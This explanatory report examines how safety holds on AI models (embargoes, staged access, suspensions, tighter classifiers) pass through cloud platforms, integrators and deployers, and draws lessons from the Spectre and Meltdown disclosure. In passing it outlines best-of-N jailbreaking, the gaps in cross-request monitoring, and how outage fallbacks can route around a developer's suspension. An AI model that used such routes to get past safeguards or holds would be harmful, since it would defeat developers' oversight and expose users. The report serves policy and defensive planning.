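# Coordinating safety holds across the AI supply chain

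## What is a safety hold, and who has to act on it?

A safety hold is a temporary limit, imposed to prevent harm, on an AI model's release, use or features, or on information about a flaw in the model. The company that trained the model usually imposes the hold, but sometimes a government does, and occasionally a customer does for its own staff. Most people use AI models through other companies' products and services, so many holds work only if those companies hear of them and act.

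A bank's mobile app might include an assistant that uses a large language model to answer customers' questions about overdrafts and lost cards. The company that trained the model is the developer, and it controls the original release. A cloud platform offers the model under an agreement with the developer, which makes the platform a distributor, a company that offers another company's model to customers. A software firm rents the model through the platform and sells the assistant to the bank. That firm is an integrator, because it builds the model into its own product. The bank is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, and the bank's customer is the user.

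*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls one organisation upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and calls the receiving organisation downstream. The paper uses public documents to map a network of 4,520 organisations and more than 37,000 links, which looks little like a single chain. In one record, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, uses OpenAI's models through a Microsoft Azure licence. Companies also hold several roles at once. OpenAI trains models, sells access to them and runs a chatbot, and a bank whose own engineers built its assistant would be both integrator and deployer.

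The EU's AI Act divides the roles slightly differently. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the developer is a "provider" and the software firm is a "downstream provider". A "distributor" makes an AI system available on the EU market. The Act distinguishes AI systems from bare models, so a cloud platform that only rents out models does not obviously count as a distributor.

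### What each company can see and do

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a customer-service chatbot much like the bank's. One organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, and a third adds filters and specialist knowledge. Each can generally see and control only the parts it manages, and typically nobody can observe the whole system.

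The developer can retrain the model, stop serving it, or change its safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. How much of the bank's traffic it can see depends on the cloud. On Amazon Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS keeps prompts and answers for the Claude Fable models for up to 30 days and may review them. Anthropic, which develops those models, receives none of this content, according to AWS's *Data retention*. On Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft confirms that Anthropic runs the model, and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that Anthropic reviews the exchanges its own safety systems flag. Google Cloud logs every prompt and response for the models it classes as "Advanced AI", and both Google and the developer run automated checks on the logs. A developer looking for misuse of the bank's assistant might therefore already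 have the conversations, or might depend on AWS to find them.

A distributor can remove a model from its catalogue or cut off a single customer. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS emails questions about suspected abuse to the address on the customer's account and may suspend a customer who does not reply. In the bank's case, that account probably belongs to the software firm, so the bank could lose its assistant without ever receiving the email.

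The software firm decides which model the assistant calls, what standing instructions the model gets and what happens when a request fails. It can set up a fallback model, which the product switches to when its usual model is unavailable or blocks a request. Anthropic's own Claude apps switch automatically after a block, but an integrator that calls the models from its own program has to set this up.

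The bank can turn the assistant off and read whatever logs its contract with the software firm provides. It cannot alter the model, and it probably cannot choose another without its own cloud account. Users see the least. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that they often have little view of what happens upstream. If the assistant starts refusing questions, a customer cannot tell whether the developer, the software firm or the bank is responsible.

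### The forms a hold takes

"Safety hold" is an umbrella term. Companies and governments use narrower terms for the different kinds of hold, and the bank and its suppliers have to respond to each kind differently.

An embargo is an agreement to keep information about a flaw private until a set date or event. Those who know the technical details withhold them from everyone else, including attackers and most customers, while the product keeps working as before. An embargo normally ends on the agreed day, with fixes ready, but it ends early if somebody publishes the details or attackers start to use the flaw. When a flaw affects several companies, telling them all privately so that they can fix it before publication is called multi-party coordinated disclosure. The processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which became public in January 2018, went through an embargo of this kind.

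The argument for secrecy is that a description good enough to repair a flaw is usually good enough to exploit it. An attacker can use it the same day, but a company needs time to write a fix, test it and get it to customers. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from FIRST, an international forum of security response teams, warns that one company's published fix can reveal the same flaw in another company's product. FIRST therefore recommends a reasonable embargo unless there is clear evidence that the flaw is already public or under attack. But nobody can be sure attackers don't already know about the flaw, and customers who hear nothing cannot protect themselves. Most researchers seem to accept that risk. FIRST cites a survey of about 400 of them in which 4% practised full public disclosure and 92% some coordinated form. As a compromise,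 a company can announce the affected product, the worst possible damage and the date of the coming fix, and leave out anything that would help an attacker find the flaw.

Staged access means that a developer releases a model, or a less restricted version of it, to chosen groups before, or instead of, the public. For example, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable is on general sale with safeguards that block or limit risky work, while only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos. Organisations approved in this way are called trusted partners. Distributors can also be involved. Members of Project Glasswing, an earlier Anthropic programme for defenders of critical software, could use their restricted model through three cloud platforms, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. Governments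 can request staged access too. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Staged access ends when the developer opens the model to everyone, which may never happen, even if the restriction was meant to be temporary.

A suspension cuts off some or all customers from a model they are already using, with the possibility of restoring access later. An order that covers only some users can lead to a suspension for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company cut off all users of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after a US order that covered only foreign nationals, because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. A suspension ends when the government lifts its order or the developer is satisfied with the repair, though customers of a cloud platform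 may wait longer for access than the developer's direct customers. Under the AI Act, a "recall" includes disabling a system that deployers already have, while a "withdrawal" stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, so a suspension as described here is closer to a recall.

The reason for a hold may be a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor one extracts something that the developer blocks only as a precaution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic published this scale while arguing that the jailbreaks reported so far in its own model were minor, and it concedes that the industry has no agreed measure of severity. As with a software flaw, keeping a jailbreak secret can give the developer time to fix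 it, but the fix is less final. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it suspects no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

Developers do much of the repair work with classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair, one that checks the user's input and one that filters the model's answer as it streams out. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a design that evaluates answers in the context of the conversation and runs its more compute-intensive check only on content that an earlier check has flagged. On Claude Opus 5, the checks also cover files and web results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, so a document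 that a bank customer uploads could trigger one. Classifiers can block harmless content or miss dangerous content, and the developer chooses how to balance the two errors. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin, to miss fewer dangerous ones.

Tightening a safeguard is the mildest hold. The model stays available, but the developer withholds certain answers from everyone, including people with good reasons to ask. A bank customer who pastes in a suspicious message and asks what the attached code does might get no answer. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the software firm's program would receive an ordinary response rather than an error, with a label that marks it as a refusal and usually gives the policy area. If the firm's engineers never wrote code to handle that label, the customer may see a blank reply.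 This kind of hold doesn't need an end date, and it eases as the developer gets better at telling misuse from legitimate work.

A deployer can also decide on its own to withhold the assistant from its customers or staff for as long as it sees fit. Large organisations can do this through policy as well as by switching a model off. For example, an organisation that forbids human review of its data on Bedrock cannot use the Claude Fable models, because Anthropic requires that review as a condition of access. These blocks can miss some copies of a model. AWS warns that its controls for restricting models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek do not cover copies that a customer has imported itself or runs directly on rented servers. DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters, so a suspension by its developer would not stop those copies either.

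### How a hold fails in a chain

A hold that depends on several companies can fail in three ways: it leaks, some parties get warning before others, or the remedy reaches only some of them.

A leak gives people outside the agreed group the details of a flaw or access to a restricted model. FIRST considers the possibility that a flaw's details could be leaked by the researcher who found it, a company whose product it affects, or a coordinator who came in to help. Leaks can be accidental or deliberate, for instance when a researcher gets no answer from a company and publishes to force a repair. An embargo that includes the cloud platform, the software firm and the bank has more potential sources of leaks than one between a researcher and a developer, which gives the developer a reason to tell fewer people.

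Warning only some people can be deliberate and useful, as when staged access gives defenders a head start on attackers, but it is a failure when those left out face the same danger and could have done something about it. This often happens because people don't know whom to warn. A company may not know every firm that builds on its product, and a researcher who reports a flaw to one company may not know which others share the faulty component. The developer of the bank's model has an agreement with the cloud platform but may never have heard of the software firm, let alone the bank. FIRST also lists cases where a company keeps quiet for competitive advantage. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) points out that such poor communication can let a flaw in one model update spread to countless downstream products.

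Even a party that hears about a problem in time may not get the fix. The patch gap is the time between a fix existing upstream and its reaching the users who need it. With ordinary software, much of the delay lies with customers, who fear that an update will break something, run a version too old for support, or do not know that their system contains the affected component. Hosted models should have a shorter gap, because a developer can change a classifier once for every product that calls its own servers. Distributors complicate this because they run models on their own platforms. Anthropic tells customers that these partners set the retirement dates for its models there, and that those dates can differ from its own. A model that the developer has retired from its own service may still be answering the bank's customers through a cloud platform.

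## How does a developer's hold reach a finished product?

When a bank customer asks the assistant about a lost card, the software firm's program sends the question to a cloud platform. The request includes the firm's credentials and the requested model's identifier, and goes to servers in a particular region. The platform checks these details before the model receives the question, and classifiers check the question and the answer. A hold can act at any of these points, or earlier, in the software firm's own program.

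### The checks on a request

The platform first checks whether the account may use the model. Most models are open to any paying customer, but restricted ones need approval. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AWS offered it only to an allow-list of approved organisations, and its account staff contacted them, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Gerstenhaber (2026), in *Claude Mythos Preview*, announced a private preview for selected Google Cloud customers. On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic alone decides who can use Mythos models, even though customers pay through Microsoft. For the newest version, Mythos 5.2, security teams and life scientists apply to Anthropic through separate verification programmes.

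An approved customer then has to prove its identity. Foundry normally accepts an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has it. For Mythos models, Anthropic tells customers to instead use Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in system. This makes it easier to withdraw one employee's access without cutting off everybody else.

The model identifier lets a developer withdraw one model and leave its others running. On Bedrock, a program requests Mythos 5 by the name "anthropic.claude-mythos-5". Foundry lets customers name each deployment themselves. If the software firm had called its deployment "card-helper", an engineer who searched the code for the suspended model's name during a hold might find nothing.

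Regional settings limit where a model runs. AWS's *Claude Mythos 5* lists a single region, in Virginia, while AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview* lists Virginia and Melbourne. A program that calls any other region cannot reach the model. But a region specifies only where the servers are, so this control could not have helped Anthropic separate foreign nationals from other users in June 2026.

Classifiers act on the content of a request. Anthropic's *Covered Models* confirms that real-time classifiers check all traffic to its most capable models, which it calls "Covered Models", including traffic through other companies' clouds. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak behind the US order in over 99% of cases. The software firm would not have had to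 rewrite its program to get that protection, though hosts do not always apply a fix at the same time. Foundry customers can also add Microsoft's guardrails, which check an agent's tools and actions as well as its text.

The company that runs the model can also stop it. In June 2026, Claude models in Microsoft's Foundry ran on Anthropic's own infrastructure, according to Anthropic. Microsoft now processes the requests in its Azure cloud, but Anthropic still operates the model, so it should be able to stop it directly. On Bedrock, Anthropic probably needs AWS to stop the model.

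The software firm can itself block requests to the model before they leave its program. If its engineers keep the model's name in a settings file, they can replace or disable the model in minutes. If they have written the name into many parts of the program, they may need to test and release a new version first.

### How monitoring passes through a cloud platform

Some misuse does not show up in any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords a prompt, often hundreds of times, until one version gets past the safeguards. A spying or extortion campaign can also consist of many requests that look harmless separately. To find these patterns, Anthropic has required prompts and answers for every Mythos and Fable model to be kept for 30 days, on every platform, since 9 June 2026. Many businesses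 had previously used Claude with zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store the exchanges.

Customers with zero retention have to change that setting before they can use these models, so the monitoring rule also works as an access control. On Bedrock, each model has a minimum retention setting. The customer chooses a setting for its account in each region, and can choose a different one for a project. If the customer's setting is below the model's minimum, AWS lists the model as unavailable or rejects the request with an error. The software firm could turn retention on in Virginia, then move the assistant to another region and have it stop working because retention was off there. On Foundry, the setting covers a whole Azure subscription, the unit in which Microsoft groups and bills a customer's services. A customer with zero retention on its subscription needs a second one for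 these models.

The rules on who may read the stored text have changed since June. At launch, Bedrock customers had to agree to send their prompts and answers to Anthropic for retention and human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). With earlier models, that content had stayed within AWS. AWS now does any human review itself, but its page for Mythos 5 still has instructions to choose the old data-sharing setting, which no longer shares anything. A cautious bank that read only that page might reject the model in the mistaken belief that its data would go to Anthropic.

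Anthropic keeps some control even on Bedrock, because it decides which customers can be exempt from retention. On services where it holds the data itself, its staff cannot read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited cases, such as when an automated system has flagged possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

Many regulated businesses found even this hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a planned alternative, designed with more than 100 customers. The customer can store the logs in its own cloud account and under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of the logged traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber weapons or the use of stolen credentials, and send any warning to the customer. No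 Anthropic employee has to read the text. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer's security team then has to provide staff to handle the alerts.

This should work well against a thief who has stolen an employee's password. It seems weaker when the customer itself is misusing the model, because the warning goes to the organisation responsible for the misuse. It also seems weaker in a chain like the bank's, where the cloud account belongs to the software firm. The firm would probably receive a warning about the bank's users, and the bank would depend on the firm to pass it on.

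OpenAI is testing a different design, called Private Safety Processing. It looks for misuse across related interactions without retaining customers' data and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A developer that receives the signal can act against a dishonest customer if the signal contains enough information to justify it.

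Anthropic planned to introduce its own system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention, which AWS allows on Bedrock until 31 December 2026. Anthropic introduced the rule so that it could monitor activity across requests, and it has temporarily given up much of that monitoring for these customers. Its real-time classifiers still apply, and it can withdraw the exemption if it finds misuse.

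### Microsoft's limit on its own staff

The retention rule appears to have led Microsoft, a large customer, to impose its own hold. Babu reported for Reuters on 10 June 2026 that the company was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers evaluated the rule. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* added that Microsoft had told staff to use its own alternatives, though other partners' models remained available.

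The reports describe a restriction during a legal review, so "barred" would be too strong a word. It was not yet clear whether the lawyers would approve the model. Reuters was relying on The Verge, which had cited unnamed sources, and neither Microsoft nor Anthropic had responded to its questions.

Microsoft was selling the same model to its customers at the time, through Foundry and its coding assistant GitHub Copilot. These positions are compatible because Microsoft, as a distributor, could let each customer decide whether retention was acceptable, but as a deployer it had to decide for its own confidential information and the customer data in its care. The worry was about where the data would go, not what Fable 5 might do, so this was a safety hold only in a loose sense. But it worked like one, and Anthropic had no say in when it would end.

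### Restricted models inside products

A developer can also let customers benefit from a restricted model without giving them direct access. Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for finding flaws in software, now runs its scans on Mythos 5.2, and its customers do not need approval from the verification programme for security teams. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model towards harmful work. The risk is much lower when the user can receive only a particular output, such as a security alert or a suggested patch.

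In practice, a company connects its code to Claude Security, Mythos scans it, and the company gets a list of findings. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* sets several limits:

- The company needs an Enterprise plan and cannot have zero data retention.
- It may scan only code that it owns and has the rights to scan. Open-source code is allowed only where it forms part of the company's own codebase.
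- Users can discuss the findings with Claude, but the chat runs on one of the models that their organisation already allows.
- When they ask Claude to write a fix, it again uses their ordinary models, and a person must approve the result.

Anthropic's *Claude Security* limits Mythos scans to its own web app. A version of the scanner that runs inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can use Mythos only if the customer's account already has access to it. A bank that reaches Claude only through Bedrock would therefore have to use the weaker scanner or buy a separate plan from Anthropic.

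These limits reduce what an attacker could do, since nobody can ask the scanner to write a working attack on a rival's network. However, each finding explains how to reach and exploit the flaw, which is useful to anyone who has stolen the code. Code on GitHub has some protection because an administrator has to install Anthropic's app and grant it access. For code on another server, the user supplies an address and an access token, and a thief who had copied the code to a private server could supply both. The ownership rule then depends largely on the customer's honesty and on Anthropic noticing the abuse.

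Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos into their products, which adds another link to the supply chain. As an integrator of a restricted model, each security company has to make sure that its customers cannot use the product to reach the model for other purposes. If Anthropic suspended Mythos, those customers could also lose a service without having known which model it relied on.

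### What a product does when its model is suspended

Suppose the developer suspends the model behind the bank's assistant at nine in the evening, and a customer whose card has just been stolen opens the app. The assistant can normally freeze a card and order a new one, but without the model it cannot interpret her message. Integrators faced choices of this kind in June 2026, when Fable 5 went offline.

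The software firm could turn off the assistant and have the app show the bank's phone number. This respects the hold completely, because no request would reach any model. However, the customer may wait on the phone while the thief spends her money, and customers who cannot easily make a phone call are even worse off.

The program could leave the assistant on the screen and return an error to every message. A clear error that gives the phone number is nearly as good as stopping. A vague error is more dangerous because the customer may keep trying or assume that the bank has frozen her card. The suspension could also interrupt a task, after the assistant has frozen the card but before it has ordered a replacement. The program therefore needs its own record of the finished steps and should show it to the customer.

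The third option is to switch to a fallback model. The customer gets an immediate answer, but from a model that the firm may hardly have tested. A weaker model might mistake "someone has used my card in Leeds" for a question about travel and give general advice. It might also be easier to trick into revealing account details. A fallback model from the same developer might share the flaw that caused the suspension.

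A backup meant for outages can undermine a developer's hold. Companies often arrange to use the same model on a second cloud in case the first one fails. If the first cloud suspends the model before the second does, the company's program will automatically switch to the second and keep using the model that the developer wants to stop. The program can't distinguish a suspension from an outage unless the error includes a reason.

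A fallback can still be the safest choice when the hold concerns a dangerous ability that the product doesn't need. If the developer had suspended the bank's model because it could write cyberattacks, a weaker model would still answer questions about overdrafts well. Anthropic used the same idea when it launched Fable 5. The less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered requests on some risky topics, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

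The best design for the bank is probably a mixture. A tested fallback can answer general questions, while an ordinary button freezes a card without using a language model. The firm would turn off less urgent actions, such as changing an address, until the hold ended or a person could handle them.

### "Deployment Corrections" and what followed

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, offered an early framework for decisions like these in *Deployment corrections*. They adapted the methods that security teams use to respond to cyberattacks. They argued that developers need ways to restrict a model that people are already using, because tests before release will miss some dangers. For example, users find new ways to combine a model with other tools, and developers update models after release.

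The paper describes five kinds of correction a developer can make: blocking particular users, limiting how often people use the model, removing or filtering some of its abilities, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting the model down. The developer can combine these according to the danger. For example, filtering suits a model that might reveal how to make a biological weapon, while a limit on the number of answers suits one that is producing misinformation in bulk.

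The work falls into four stages. In preparation, the developer decides what would trigger a correction and who may order one, and agrees fallback options with downstream users. It then monitors the model's behaviour and use. If it finds a serious problem, it applies the correction, tells regulators and customers, and activates the fallbacks. Afterwards it repairs the model, restores the service and reviews what went wrong.

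In a hypothetical case from the paper, a company raises the hourly limit on prompts, which makes automated agents built on its model much more useful. Journalists discover that people are using such agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved critical customers, such as emergency services. It emails its other customers and contacts critical ones it had failed to pre-approve about other systems they could use. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying those responsible and adding further restrictions.

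The list of critical customers is a good idea, but it would be hard to compile in a long supply chain. If an ambulance service bought its software from an integrator, which rented the model from a cloud platform, the developer might not know about the service until its system failed. The paper's advice to agree fallbacks in advance has the same weakness, unless each company passes the request on to its own customers.

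O'Brien and colleagues also expected developers to hesitate to make corrections, because a correction can damage a company's reputation and income, expose it to legal claims, and lose it customers to less cautious competitors. They recommended dedicated response teams, contracts that allow for corrections, and a common approach across the industry.

A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), treated corrections as one layer in a wider system of defences, meant to catch dangers that earlier risk assessments had missed. By 2026, Anthropic was using most of the toolkit. It restricted who could use Mythos, filtered what Fable could do, limited the uses of Claude Security, and in June shut Fable 5 down for everyone. It is unclear whether the paper influenced any of this, but it described the main options beforehand. It offered less guidance for a developer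 whose model runs on several clouds, with different logs and different people reading them.

### Why a hold on open weights must come first

The 2023 framework excludes open-source models on the grounds that the restrictions are largely unenforceable on them. Every check on the bank's request happens on a computer that belongs to the software firm, the cloud platform or the developer. But anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it on their own computer, without an account or a regional setting, and can leave out any classifier that would normally check the answers. The developer can take down the download page, and cloud platforms can stop offering the model, but neither can retrieve copies people have already downloaded. A hold meant to cover everyone therefore has to begin before the developer publishes the weights.

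A developer can leave time for a safety hold by offering a model through its own service before publishing the weights. If someone discovers a dangerous flaw in the meantime, the developer can withhold the weights while it retrains the model. After publication, it can only release a corrected version and hope that people switch to it. Developers may also delay publication for commercial or technical reasons, so a delay alone does not prove that there was a safety hold.

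Precautions taken during training carry over to every copy of the weights. If a developer removes material about cyberattacks from the training data, for example, no downloaded copy will have been trained on it. But the developer cannot tighten the precaution later in those copies, and anyone who has the weights can train the model further.

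## What went wrong when Spectre and Meltdown were kept secret?

A chipmaker that learns of a flaw in its processors cannot take back the ones people already have, much as a developer cannot take back model weights it has published. Spectre and Meltdown came from a shortcut in many Intel, AMD and Arm processors, which save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If a processor guesses wrong, it discards the results, but traces of them remain in the cache, a small store of fast memory. Horn (2018), of Google's security research team Project Zero, showed that an attacker could detect those traces by timing how long memory takes to respond, and use them to work out protected data. One test program with full control of a virtual machine, the kind of partitioned server that cloud customers rent, read the underlying computer's memory at about 1,500 bytes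 a second. That memory could contain passwords, encryption keys or another customer's documents.

No single company could fix Spectre and Meltdown. Art Manion works at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that helps companies handle security flaws. He told the US Senate that protection generally required changes to both the operating system and the microcode, the updatable low-level instructions inside a processor (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018). Only redesigned chips would fully remove most of the flaws. Chipmakers had to supply the microcode, and computer makers had to pass it on to owners. Microsoft, Apple and the developers of Linux had to change their operating systems. Cloud hosts had to install these fixes and restart their servers, because one customer might attack another on the same machine. Their customers then had to update the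 operating systems they ran on those servers.

### Seven months of work, and an early end

Project Zero reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. It normally gives companies 90 days before it publishes, which would have meant publishing at the end of August. According to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*, Project Zero extended the deadline because the flaws and their fixes were complex. Publication was then planned for 9 January 2018. Project Zero set the timetable after consulting the companies, but the chipmakers decided whom to tell.

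Linux was difficult to repair in secret because its developers work in public. For Meltdown, their cover story was KAISER, a set of patches that researchers at Graz University of Technology in Austria had already written to defend against an older, less serious attack. The patches separate the memory of the kernel, the core of an operating system, from that of ordinary programs. Because they had this earlier purpose, developers could discuss them openly without mentioning Meltdown. In *Kernel hacking behind closed doors*, Gleixner (2019), a senior kernel developer, recounts that the patches appeared in October, and that developers cleaned them up in November and merged them into Linux in December.

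But the patches slowed computers down, and Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, usually blocks changes that do that. On a conference panel, Kees Cook, who works on kernel security at Google, imitated the outsiders' reaction: "Wow, Linus is happy with this, something is terribly wrong" (Edge, 2018, *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities*). In November, the researcher Alex Ionescu had noticed similar changes in a test version of Windows. Then, over Christmas, an AMD engineer wrote to a Linux mailing list that AMD's chips did not need the new protection because they did not allow speculative access to privileged data. From that, any expert could tell roughly where Intel's flaw lay.

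A blogger known as Python Sweetness put many of the clues together on 1 January. The next day, The Register's *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018) described the problem and predicted that the fix would slow Intel machines by 5 to 30%. By 3 January, people outside the embargo were publishing code that demonstrated an attack. The companies and researchers disclosed both flaws that day, six days earlier than planned.

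### Who learned when

Several participants later gave dates. Joyce Kim, Arm's chief marketing officer, explained the company's decisions to the Senate in *Testimony of Joyce Kim* (2018). SearchSecurity's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018) describes a session at the 2018 Black Hat conference where security managers from Google, Microsoft and Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, compared their experiences. eWeek reported a talk by the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman. For the computer makers, The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018) cites a leaked Intel memo.

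| Date | Who heard | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Intel, AMD and Arm | Horn |
| Within 10 days | Companies that design their own chips on Arm's architecture | Kim |
| Mid-July | Google's incident response team | SearchSecurity |
| By August | Microsoft, Apple and others | Gleixner |
| 25 October | Some Linux kernel developers, through rumours | eWeek |
| 29 November | One group of computer makers | The Register |
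| End of November | Red Hat, officially | SearchSecurity |
| Around Christmas | The BSD projects, which make a family of free operating systems | Edge |
| 3 January 2018 | US-CERT, the US government's team for security warnings, and CERT/CC | SecurityWeek |

Accounts differ on when Red Hat learned of the flaws. In Gleixner's timeline, Red Hat and SUSE, another Linux company, heard in September, more than two months before the date Red Hat's own representative gave. Perhaps a few engineers knew before the company received formal notice.

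Google's incident responders learned of the flaws about 45 days late because of a misread email. Project Zero, the Google team that found the flaws, doesn't give its parent company advance notice, to avoid accusations of favouritism. As Matt Linton of Google explained in SearchSecurity's *Meltdown and Spectre disclosure suffered "extraordinary miscommunication"* (2018), the team's first report to the chipmakers mentioned that Google did not know and that the chipmakers were responsible for telling others. The chipmakers apparently missed that passage and assumed that Google had heard from its own researchers. Smaller companies were also left out, which is not surprising given that even the company whose staff found the flaws was missed.

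The BSD operating system projects learned of the flaws about eleven days before the embargo broke. That period fell over Christmas and was hardly enough time to redesign how an operating system manages memory. Benno Rice, a FreeBSD developer, did not think the late notice was malicious, but the projects had working relationships with many of the companies involved and had expected better.

Even those who knew about the flaws often could not discuss them with each other. Intel dealt separately with SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical, which publishes the Linux version Ubuntu. It never told Oracle, according to Kroah-Hartman, and it excluded Debian, a very widely used version of Linux run by volunteers. The Linux companies would normally have worked on a fix together, but each produced a different one until Intel let them talk to each other in the last week of December. The fixes for Spectre were in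 a worse state than those for Meltdown, because developers had no cover story that would let them work in public. According to Gleixner, Intel did not tell the kernel's specialists in Intel-type processors about Spectre until 21 December.

The larger companies had similar trouble at first. Until November, they mostly dealt with the chipmakers rather than with one another. Nobody included web browsers in the effort until late October, when Microsoft showed that an attack could work through a browser. Eric Doerr of Microsoft described a face-to-face meeting in early November as the turning point. Paul Turner, a Google engineer, explained Retpoline, a software defence he had developed, to competitors. "Up until then, we were all afraid to talk to one another," Linton said.

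### Chinese companies, the US government and the smaller clouds

In January 2018, the Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had warned some Chinese customers before the US government. Fox Business carried the story in full as *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*. Lenovo, the computer maker, acknowledged that it had worked on the flaws with industry partners before 3 January. The evidence for Alibaba, China's largest seller of cloud services, is weaker because the newspaper relied on one unnamed person. The Senate Commerce Committee later confirmed that the telecoms company Huawei had also known early, according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*. Huawei's warning may have come from a chipmaker other than Intel.

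An official at the US Department of Homeland Security said its staff found out from the news on 3 January, and the White House's top cybersecurity official said the National Security Agency had not known either. So some Chinese companies did hear about the flaws before the US government. It is much less certain that the Chinese government also heard early. Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, called this a "near certainty" because the authorities there routinely monitor such conversations. Alibaba called the suggestion that it had passed anything on "speculative and baseless", and the researchers the Journal interviewed knew of no misuse.

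Intel gave two explanations for not telling the US government about the flaws. It told the Journal that it had planned to brief the government before 9 January but the news broke first. It argued in its letter to Congress that it had no need to share the flaws because hackers had not exploited them, according to techpartner.news' *Intel didn't tell US govt about Meltdown, Spectre until they went public*. If both are accurate, Intel was planning a briefing in the last six days of a seven-month embargo.

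Members of Congress criticised the companies for not warning the government promptly. The House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to seven companies on 24 January and published their replies on 22 February, SC Magazine reported. None of the seven had told US-CERT or CERT/CC before the flaws became public. The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on 11 July, which Intel declined to attend. Its chairman, John Thune, called the late and missing notifications "a big mistake", and Senator Maggie Hassan wanted ways to require the government's suppliers to warn it promptly. However, keeping Chinese companies out would have been impractical. Lenovo, for example, could not have prepared its customers' computers without knowing something was wrong. Manion pointed out in Defense One's *China Likely Knew about Spectre and Meltdown Bugs Before the US* (2018) that a global repair can hardly avoid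 involving foreign firms, and that nobody has much control over what those firms tell their governments.

Smaller cloud companies had a more practical complaint, that their larger competitors had been given more time to prepare. Microsoft, Google and Amazon could announce soon after the leak that their cloud customers were largely protected, but Joyent, an American cloud company owned by Samsung, had received no warning. "Other folks had a six-month head start," said Bryan Cantrill, its chief technology officer. DigitalOcean was still testing a fix on 19 January, and Rackspace had several teams working on one later that month, though the Journal does not specify what notice, if any, either had received. Divio, which hosts websites, also learned of the flaws when the embargo broke. It kept its customers' sites online but blocked changes to them, and moved some services to Amazon data centres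 that already had the fixes.

Smaller hosting companies bought many processors from Intel and faced the same danger as their larger competitors. Jonathan Corbet, who chaired the panel that Edge reported on, worried that giving early notice only to the largest hosts gives them a commercial advantage. In January 2018, a customer who cared about security had a good reason to move to a larger cloud provider.

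### An uneven remedy

According to Reuters, Google began deploying patches for Meltdown and one variant of Spectre in September 2017 and had a patch for the other variant by December. Microsoft released its remaining patches for supported versions of Windows soon after the disclosure. Linux had its defence against Meltdown ready, but Gleixner counted three competing sets of Spectre patches, all broken. The developers had too little information to settle their arguments. After ten days of frantic work, Gleixner told his colleagues that those days had been more horrible than all the work on Meltdown, and asked everyone to take a break.

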